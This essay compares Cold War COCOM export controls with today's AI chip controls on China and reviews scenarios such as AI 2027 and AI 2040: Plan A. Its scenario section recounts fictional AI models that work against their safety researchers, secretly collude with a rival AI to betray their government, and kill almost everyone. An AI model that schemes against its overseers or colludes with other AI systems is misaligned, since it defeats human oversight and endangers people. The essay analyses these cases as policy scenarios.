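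Both sides of the chip debate can cite COCOM. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) is more pessimistic. The disagreement is mostly about whether COCOM kept Soviet technology behind. It could have done that and still made the arms race more dangerous.

### How COCOM worked

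COCOM was not based on a treaty. Its members probably made only a gentlemen's agreement in November 1949, and they began work in January 1950, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The first seven members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. West Germany, Canada, Norway and Denmark joined within months, and Portugal, Japan, Greece and Turkey by 1953. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s, bringing the total to seventeen.

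Many European governments had doubts about the embargo, but they needed American money. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe. The Battle Act of 1951 let Washington cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods, though it never did.

The committee kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods. Most arguments were about the industrial list, which covered products with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members agreed to ban sales of some of these products, sell others only in limited quantities, and monitor how buyers used the rest. By one estimate, the embargo covered 86 items in 1949, 285 in early 1952 (during the Korean War) and 149 in 1976.

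COCOM's decisions had to be unanimous, but no member was legally bound to obey them. A government that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked the others for an exception, and they usually agreed. Of 1,087 requests in 1977, COCOM rejected 31, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. Yet the United States made nearly half of all requests in the 1970s, largely because its companies led the world in computers. Computers made up half to two-thirds of the value of approved exceptions from 1973 to 1977.

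The CIA attributed the loosening of controls up to 1979 to growing Soviet production, COCOM members' wish for trade, and new suppliers outside the group. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, the United States persuaded its allies to stop granting exceptions for the Soviet Union. COCOM also settled a ten-year dispute over computers by lifting controls on the less powerful ones. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, part of a 1987 report, judged COCOM "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect". It considered sales through non-member countries the system's greatest weakness.

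### Copying IBM

Computing is the closest Cold War parallel to AI chips. In the 1960s Soviet engineers designed several families of computers that couldn't run one another's programs. At the end of the decade, Moscow decided to copy the IBM System/360 so that its machines could run software already written for IBM's. Some leading Soviet designers objected that copying would always leave the country behind. The copies, called Ryad, appeared in the early 1970s, roughly seven years after IBM delivered its first 360s.

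By then IBM was selling the System/370, and Soviet engineers began copying that too. They copied chips as well. The US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes a modified Soviet version of Intel's 8080A microprocessor with a part number similar to the original's. It also reports that Soviet factories had directly copied a family of Texas Instruments chips for use in missiles and other weapons.

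Copying Western technology gave Soviet industry working designs but kept it behind the West. Lind and Mastanduno cite the historian Chris Miller's argument that Western technology had already advanced by the time Soviet engineers could reproduce a factory. The Defense Department expected the problem to get worse, because copying a newer chip meant tracing hundreds of thousands of connections and mastering the manufacturing processes.

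Western controls made copying more attractive to the Soviet Union because it couldn't buy all the computers it wanted. But they didn't force it to abandon its own designs, so they weren't solely responsible for its lag, which copying prolonged.

### Shopping lists and spies

The Soviet Union organised its collection of Western technology much like a purchasing department. Weapons designers sent requests to the Military Industrial Commission, which listed and ranked them and allotted money. According to the US Department of Defense, the commission reserved about half a billion rubles a year for this, equivalent to $1.4 billion in 1980. It then gave the lists to the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU) and other agencies, including allied East European services.

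The KGB's science and technology branch, Directorate T, had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad in groups known as Line X. The GRU was even more productive for several important weapons ministries. About 90% of the roughly 100,000 documents the Soviets collected each year were unclassified.

Soviet buyers often used middlemen to get equipment they couldn't buy legally. One of them, a West German named Richard Mueller, at one time had more than 75 companies to disguise his purchases. In 1983 he tried to send seven powerful American computers to the Soviet Union through South Africa and West Germany, but Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment.

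The West learned the scale of the effort from Vladimir Vetrov, a Directorate T officer who passed documents to French intelligence in the early 1980s under the code name Farewell. Lind and Mastanduno report that the Pentagon relied on his documents for its estimates. The 1985 study is unsigned, but Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, attribute it to the CIA. Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, hinted at the same thing when he sent out a copy, telling the recipient that its graphics and style might look familiar (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*).

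| What the 1985 study reported | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Western hardware collected, 1976–80 | Over 30,000 pieces, about half of them used |
| Technical documents collected, 1976–80 | Over 400,000, about a fifth of them used |
| Requests met each year, wholly or partly | About a third |
| Military research projects helped each year, early 1980s | Over 5,000 |
| Major pieces of chipmaking equipment acquired, early 1970s to early 1980s | Over 2,500 |

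Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter saved five years in developing a radar, though the managers behind such estimates had reason to exaggerate. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who wanted tighter controls, complained that "we are subsidizing the military buildup of the Soviet Union" (Los Angeles Times, 1985). The study concluded that new Soviet weapons still took about as long to reach the armed forces but were better when they arrived.

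COCOM members also broke the rules. In 1987 American analysts discovered unusually advanced propellers on Soviet submarines. Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg had sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter propellers. Lind and Mastanduno report that Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered when it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment. Because COCOM was voluntary, one member's violation made it harder for the others to turn down business.

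### How much of the lag came from the controls?

Official estimates of the Soviet lag differ widely. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead in electronics of two to five years. The 1985 study put the Western lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and four to six years a decade later. These figures can't all measure the same thing. Mountain also had an interest in showing that controls worked, and Weinberger's Pentagon had an interest in showing that leaks were damaging.

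The 1985 study attributed most Soviet progress in chips to acquired Western equipment. If that was right, lack of access may have accounted for up to about six years of the West's earlier lead, or roughly half. The other four to six years of the lead remained despite one of the largest efforts ever made to obtain another country's technology.

Levin and colleagues, at Stanford's Hoover Institution, give the controls less credit. The United States relaxed them in 1969 and tightened them ten years later, but the gap never closed. The researchers blame the Soviet system, under which acquiring a finished machine was easier than training and managing the people needed to build on it. In 1985, a modern computing centre needed engineers, programmers, analysts and managers as well as hardware.

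Central planning also gave factory managers little reason to try anything new, because installing unfamiliar equipment could make them miss their quotas. Lind and Mastanduno describe British exporters of chemical equipment who wrote the instruction "open valve A". Soviet managers insisted on a version with directions to use both hands and turn the valve three times counterclockwise. Without ordinary customers demanding better products, civilian industry also gained little from military research.

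The evidence suggests that COCOM still lengthened a technological lag that would have existed anyway. Philip Hanson, in a study that Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. The Soviets also failed to meet about two-thirds of their technology requests each year, which the Defense Department attributed partly to export controls.

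### Did denial make the arms race more dangerous?

The Warsaw Pact had more tanks in Europe than NATO did, and NATO was prepared to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a war there. In the late 1970s the Pentagon looked to electronics to make up for Soviet numbers, developing guided weapons, better sensors and aircraft that radar could hardly detect. CSET's *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence* credits Western economic and technological advantages with helping NATO offset Soviet military advantages. If NATO could stop an invasion without nuclear weapons, a war was less likely to become nuclear. Controls reduced the danger to the extent that they delayed Soviet versions of the new conventional weapons.

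Controls also made Soviet weapons more expensive. The Pentagon claimed that the illegal exports it blocked in 1985 could have saved the Soviet military as much as $12 billion over ten years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *East bloc illegally tried to acquire critical Western technology*. But higher costs didn't stop the Soviet nuclear arsenal from growing into the mid-1980s.

Soviet leaders had reason to see the new American weapons as a threat. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, warned in 1984 that conventional weapons were becoming almost as destructive as weapons of mass destruction. Starting in 1981, the KGB ordered its officers abroad to watch for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. A declassified 1990 review for the American president describes a KGB computer model that scored Soviet power relative to that of the United States, which was set at 100.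 Its operators considered 60 safe and 40 dangerously low, and by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. In November 1983, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer, the Soviets put some nuclear-capable aircraft on alert.

This is the best Cold War evidence that falling behind can make a government dangerously nervous, but it is much weaker evidence against export controls. By the Pentagon's own figures, the Western lead in microelectronics roughly halved in the decade before the scare. Moscow also had more immediate reasons for alarm, including new American missiles in West Germany and President Reagan's plan for missile defences. If central planning caused much of the lag, the controls caused at most a small part of the fear.

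The history of arms control doesn't show a simple relationship between denial and danger either.

| Years | Controls on the Soviet Union | Military relations |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–79 | Looser | Treaties on missiles and missile defences in 1972, another signed in 1979 |
| 1980–84 | Tighter, with no exceptions | War scare, and a Soviet walkout from missile talks in 1983 |
| 1985–91 | Tight until about 1990, then looser | Treaties cutting nuclear weapons in 1987 and 1991 |

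The invasion of Afghanistan both led to the tighter controls and damaged relations, so the middle row is not clear evidence that denying technology provokes a rival. The 1987 treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles, came after seven years of strict controls and two and a half years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. Denying technology evidently didn't make arms control impossible, but there is no good evidence that it led Moscow to negotiate, since Gorbachev had many other reasons to want a deal.

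Washington sometimes tried to use the controls for bargaining. Some State Department officials favoured relaxing them to encourage the Soviets to agree to arms control. Lind and Mastanduno report that the allies objected to turning COCOM into a political instrument and that American and foreign companies complained about unpredictable rules.

The effect on danger also depended on what the technology did. In the 1970s the Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of their missiles. An accurate missile can destroy an enemy's missiles before launch, which gives each side a reason to fire first. Quieter propellers made Soviet submarines a greater threat to Western shipping, but a government that trusts its missile submarines to survive an attack has less reason to launch in a panic. The United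 States was right to treat the Toshiba sale as a military loss, though it is unclear whether the sale made nuclear war more likely.

Denying the Soviets technology also created a danger of sabotage. Gus Weiss, who worked on the American response to the Farewell documents, later wrote that the United States let Soviet buyers get deliberately flawed chips and designs, and that some of the chips ended up in military equipment. Unreliable electronics would weaken the Soviet military, but they could also cause accidents in a country with thousands of nuclear warheads.

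Better computers alone didn't prevent such accidents. In 1980 a faulty chip caused American warning systems to show Soviet missiles that didn't exist. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered reflected sunlight as an American launch, and the officer on duty correctly judged it a false alarm. The two governments had reason to share ways of preventing accidental war, and sometimes did so during the embargo, as when the United States told the Soviets about locks for nuclear weapons.

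### How far the case carries over to China

COCOM had an easier target than today's controls do. Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* argues that limited trade between the blocs made Cold War controls more effective. According to Lind and Mastanduno, trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded 10% of COCOM countries' total trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can withhold minerals their factories need.

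The allies also agreed more about the threat then. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* contrasts the consensus Washington kept through the Cold War with today's weakening alliances. Even then, when the United States tried in the early 1980s to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, European governments told the companies to ignore the ban, even though Soviet forces were across a nearby border. The Netherlands, home of the most important lithography company, faces no such threat from China.

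Lind and Mastanduno advise against creating a new COCOM because it would force allies to choose openly between Washington and Beijing. But without one, the United States announced controls before its partners did, and Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile chips and chipmaking machines.

China probably differs most from the Soviet Union in its ability to use the technology it gets. Levin and colleagues think China has some of the organisational problems that held back the Soviet Union, and that these may preserve the American lead better than controls would. Lind and Mastanduno think China absorbs foreign technology well, and point to its success in solar panels, batteries and telecommunications. The evidence from AI supports Lind and Mastanduno, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with far less compute. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) argues that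 controls with little empirical scrutiny may have been good enough against an isolated and inefficient Soviet system, but that the effects of today's controls need to be analysed continuously.

If Lind and Mastanduno are right, controls can do less to China than COCOM's record suggests, because the Soviet system itself caused much of the country's technological lag. Chinese companies sell to demanding customers at home and abroad, and can earn money to pay for their own chips. Commercial demand also drives the American industry. In the Cold War, Washington could expect a defence contractor to accept lost sales, but Nvidia's main business is selling to private companies.

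AI leads are also much shorter than the leads COCOM protected. Abiri notes that one measure of the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A two-year delay was modest for a weapon that took ten years to develop and stayed in service for decades, but in AI it would be longer than the entire measured lead. So controls too leaky to matter much against Soviet weapons might still matter in AI, if powerful systems are coming soon. They would also need more frequent updates than COCOM made in the mid-1980s, when it reviewed its list about every four years. In 1991, with the Soviet bloc gone, the National Academies' *Elements of a New Response* warned that COCOM's credibility depended on adapting to new political and military realities.

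The Cold War is least useful as a guide to loss of control of AI. Neither an IBM computer nor a Soviet one five years behind it was dangerous in itself. COCOM's members could therefore try to slow the Soviet Union while developing their own technology as fast as they liked, and the United States used its advantage in electronics to build better weapons. An advanced AI system, however, could cause a disaster without any army using it, perhaps in the leading country first. COCOM never required its members to use their lead to improve safety.

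## What scenarios say China would do if denied compute

No state has yet fallen behind while a rival built AI smarter than people, so there is no precedent for what China would do. Several groups have instead written scenarios or run games in which people play governments and companies. These can help test whether a chain of choices holds together and uncover options nobody had considered, but they can't establish how likely the chain is. If a story has eight steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of the whole story is 17%. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts this trade-off for the scenario he co-wrote, saying that vague claims are more likely to be true but detailed ones give people specific hypotheses to examine.

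The best known of these scenarios is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), who repeatedly asked what would happen next and started over many times. In the story, the leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. The writers consider the scenario much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, because from 2027 AI does more and more of the research. They think progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they describe.

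Tabletop games add decisions that a writer might not think of. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people, according to a teaching walkthrough of the scenario. The scenario doesn't report who played China or what those players did when they ran short of chips, so the exercises add little independent evidence about how China would respond. Players also risk nothing by invading Taiwan, so they may be more willing to try it than a real government would be.

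### Pooling chips and stealing a model

In the story, China has 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. It has doubled its stock in a year by adding 800,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips, 450,000 of smuggled chips and 250,000 of legal imports. Its best models are six months behind OpenBrain's.

In the scenario, Beijing then pools its AI resources. It starts to nationalise AI research, and almost half of the country's AI compute goes to a group led by DeepCent. Over 80% of new chips go to a single site beside a nuclear power plant.

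Pooling chips in one project would let China respond to a shortage without obtaining more. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a companion essay, estimates that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%, while OpenAI had only 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. If one Chinese project gathered 10% and the leading American company had 15–20%, the American company would have only 1.5 to 2 times as many chips as the Chinese project, even though the United States had five times as many as China.

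OpenBrain still pulls ahead because its models speed up its research. Chinese spies believe they can steal a model's weights (its trained parameters), but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain would then improve its security. They must choose between stealing now and waiting for a better model. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, a model that can triple the speed of algorithmic progress.

The United States retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage because the Chinese site has cut its outside connections. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. By August DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and working at half its pace, mainly for lack of chips. Washington tightens the export controls again, so Beijing expects to fall further behind. Its doves suggest another theft, and its hawks suggest action against Taiwan. Chinese diplomats also raise the idea of an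 arms control treaty, but the Americans aren't interested.

### One lead, two endings

In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using it in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

DeepCent is two months behind in both endings of AI 2027, so the size of the lead doesn't determine the vote on whether to slow down. In one ending, public anger and the committee members' own fears tip the vote towards slowing down. In the other, the race continues, the lead grows to three months, and China offers unprecedented concessions for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" The Americans had earlier refused to stop because their lead was too short. Now they refuse because it is growing, and in 2030 the AI systems kill almost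 everyone.

The slowdown ending gives more support to chip denial. OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a more transparent but less capable model and loses its lead entirely. The President then arranges for OpenBrain to take over most of the chips of five American rivals, which gives it half of the world's compute and five times as much as DeepCent. Within a few months it is ahead again. The compute gap let OpenBrain give up its lead to work on safety and then regain it, much as supporters of the controls hope. But OpenBrain could do this only after the government shut down its American competitors' projects, which export controls can't do.

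DeepCent behaves as critics of the controls fear. It suspects that its model is misaligned, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a quick alignment method that doesn't work. Its next model secretly strikes a bargain with OpenBrain's model that betrays the Chinese government. The outcome is tolerable for people only because the American system is safe and more powerful. Even in this ending, once the US regains its lead, the President tries to win outright, and the two countries make a deal only months later.

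The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls the racing ending the only realistic one and says the slowdown ending relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, doesn't recommend the slowdown ending either.

### How the forecast has held up

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which covers only 2025, found that, on quantitative measures, AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. If that pace continued, the theft of Agent-2 would move from February 2027 to early 2028, and the committee's vote to early 2029.

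The story's figures for China were fairly accurate. Its six-month lag is within the range measured in 2026, and its 3 million H100-equivalents are close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.7 million. Its political predictions look less accurate. Beijing has not nationalised its AI developers or gathered their chips in one place, although both begin by mid-2026 in the story. Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones with the help of rented chips and distillation, which play little part in the story.

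A slower timetable would change the result. The AI Futures Project forecasts that if Washington enforces the controls as poorly as it did in 2025, a slight American lead in 2027 will shrink to almost nothing by 2030. It expects strict enforcement, extended to key equipment and components, to preserve a strong lead until 2035 or later. The group would prefer both countries to stop racing, but it tells readers who mainly want America to win that nothing matters more than enforcing the controls.

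### Sabotage by the side that is behind

In *AI 2027*, the American side does most of the successful sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, focuses more on what the weaker side would do. A state with a decisive lead in AI might be able to disarm its rivals, or might lose control of a system that then harmed those rivals too. Rivals therefore have reason to act first, by hacking the leader's AI projects or, if that fails, by attacking its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They think the threat could keep every state from trying for dominance, if governments handle it carefully. They suggest, among other things, that states make clear in advance how they would escalate and build data centres far from cities.

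If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, a larger lead puts the leading country in more danger, at least when its rival expects it to press on. Export controls that lengthen the lead would then make an attack more likely. Yet their paper also calls on governments to track advanced chips and restrict access to them, as governments do with the materials for nuclear weapons. These restrictions are meant mainly to keep chips from terrorists, so someone could support tracking every chip and still think it unwise to deny chips to China.

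Barnett and Scher doubt that such a standoff would be stable. Each government would have to be able to detect a dangerous advance in the other's work and stop it in time. AI projects would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let a rival state in. That may be possible while frontier training takes many thousands of chips, but it might not last. They rate the risk of war as high, the same as in an American race for dominance, but the risk of losing control as lower because AI would develop more slowly.

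Governments might also misjudge who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like missiles, so both sides could expect to win a war. The worst fear is that a superintelligent system could find a country's nuclear submarines or shoot down its missiles, leaving it unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence. If Beijing agreed with him, it would have less reason to strike first. But Rendall and colleagues note that even a mistaken fear could make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

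A very long lead would also make cyberattacks, the follower's mildest option, less effective. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's growing advantage makes American hacking more effective and China's less so. A country whose cyberattacks no longer worked would have to choose between giving up and using force.

### Taiwan

Force could mean an attack on Taiwan, where, in the story, TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips. China doesn't invade in either ending, but in the slowdown ending it considers war if it can't get a joint slowdown.

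Denying China chips changes how much new compute each side would lose if TSMC's factories stopped. In the story's figures for the year to mid-2026, imported and smuggled chips supply nearly half of the compute China adds. If Huawei's chips all came from Chinese factories, China would lose only that share, while the United States would lose four-fifths of its new supply. If Huawei still needed TSMC's wafers, China would lose almost all of its new supply too.

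An attack would also leave the chips already in American data centres untouched. In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives about eight months after Beijing's hawks call for action, so losing TSMC might not stop OpenBrain in time. The loss would matter more in a slower race. In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a scenario posted on a forum, TSMC is destroyed and both countries rush to build new factories, which take over four years to finish. For about five years, nobody can train models much more than ten times larger than before. China has most to gain from attacking if it expects decisive AI in several years, because the threat would be close enough to frighten it but the loss of chips would still have time to slow the US.

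### An agreement backed by threats

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's call for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would develop AI gradually. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, write that the economy would still roughly double every year.

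Astral Codex Ten explains that the scenario's deal should benefit each side even if it expects the other to cheat as much as it can. Joint control of new chips and audits of data centres provide part of the assurance against cheating. The rest, according to Fudenberg and Koh, comes from the threat of destroying the other side's data centres. The plan would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, so that each government could destroy the other's.

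Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that data centres built to be vulnerable may tempt a government to seize or destroy them first, perhaps during a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive an attack, but these data centres couldn't. He also complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places on a map. A defender of the plan could reply that a government would expect to lose its own data centres if it struck first, but this would restrain it only if the other side could still retaliate.

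*AI 2027* and *Plan A*, two scenarios by the same authors, differ most in how Washington responds to a proposed slowdown. China wants one in both endings of *AI 2027*, largely because it has less compute. The United States refuses while it is winning, but accepts in *Plan A*. Denying China chips can therefore give Beijing a reason to negotiate without producing an agreement.

| Scenario | American lead | Does the leader stop? | Outcome |
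|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, racing ending | 2 to 3 months | No | AI kills almost everyone |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | 2 months, lost and regained | Briefly, under public pressure | Safe American AI, unsafe Chinese AI |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Possibly decisive | Only if threats deter it | A tense standoff, or sabotage |
| Anthropic's good 2028 | 12 to 24 months | Not described | Democracies set the rules |
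| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Matters less under joint limits | Yes, with China | Superintelligence in 2040 |

In these scenarios, whoever is ahead never stops just because the lead is long. The writers chose these outcomes, so the scenarios aren't evidence about real governments, but even writers who favour strict controls add something else to bring about a pause.

### What China has done so far

| Chinese response | Where it appears | By early December 2026 |
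|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made, smuggled or rented chips | *AI 2027*, Anthropic's 2028 | Observed |
| Pooling chips in one project | *AI 2027* | Not observed |
| Distillation | Anthropic's 2028 | Reported by American developers |
| Theft of model weights | *AI 2027* | Not publicly confirmed |
| Sabotage of American AI projects | *AI 2027*, *Superintelligence Strategy* | Not publicly confirmed |
| Force against Taiwan | Considered in *AI 2027* | Not observed |
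| Negotiation | *AI 2027*, *AI 2040* | Observed, with few results |

China has so far relied on the less risky responses. This is only mildly reassuring, because governments hide theft and sabotage, and the scenarios mostly place the drastic responses later, when one side's AI is doing most of the research and its lead looks permanent.

Of China's possible responses, negotiation has the longest record. CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University, has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019, three years before the first chip controls. Official talks have been harder. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the Americans sent technical experts to the Geneva talks while China sent foreign policy experts, and it urges Washington to reject any exchange of chips for safety commitments. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*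 is more hopeful. It notes that the two presidents' 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons was brief and non-binding, but went further than anything the two governments had agreed on other shared problems in fifteen years.
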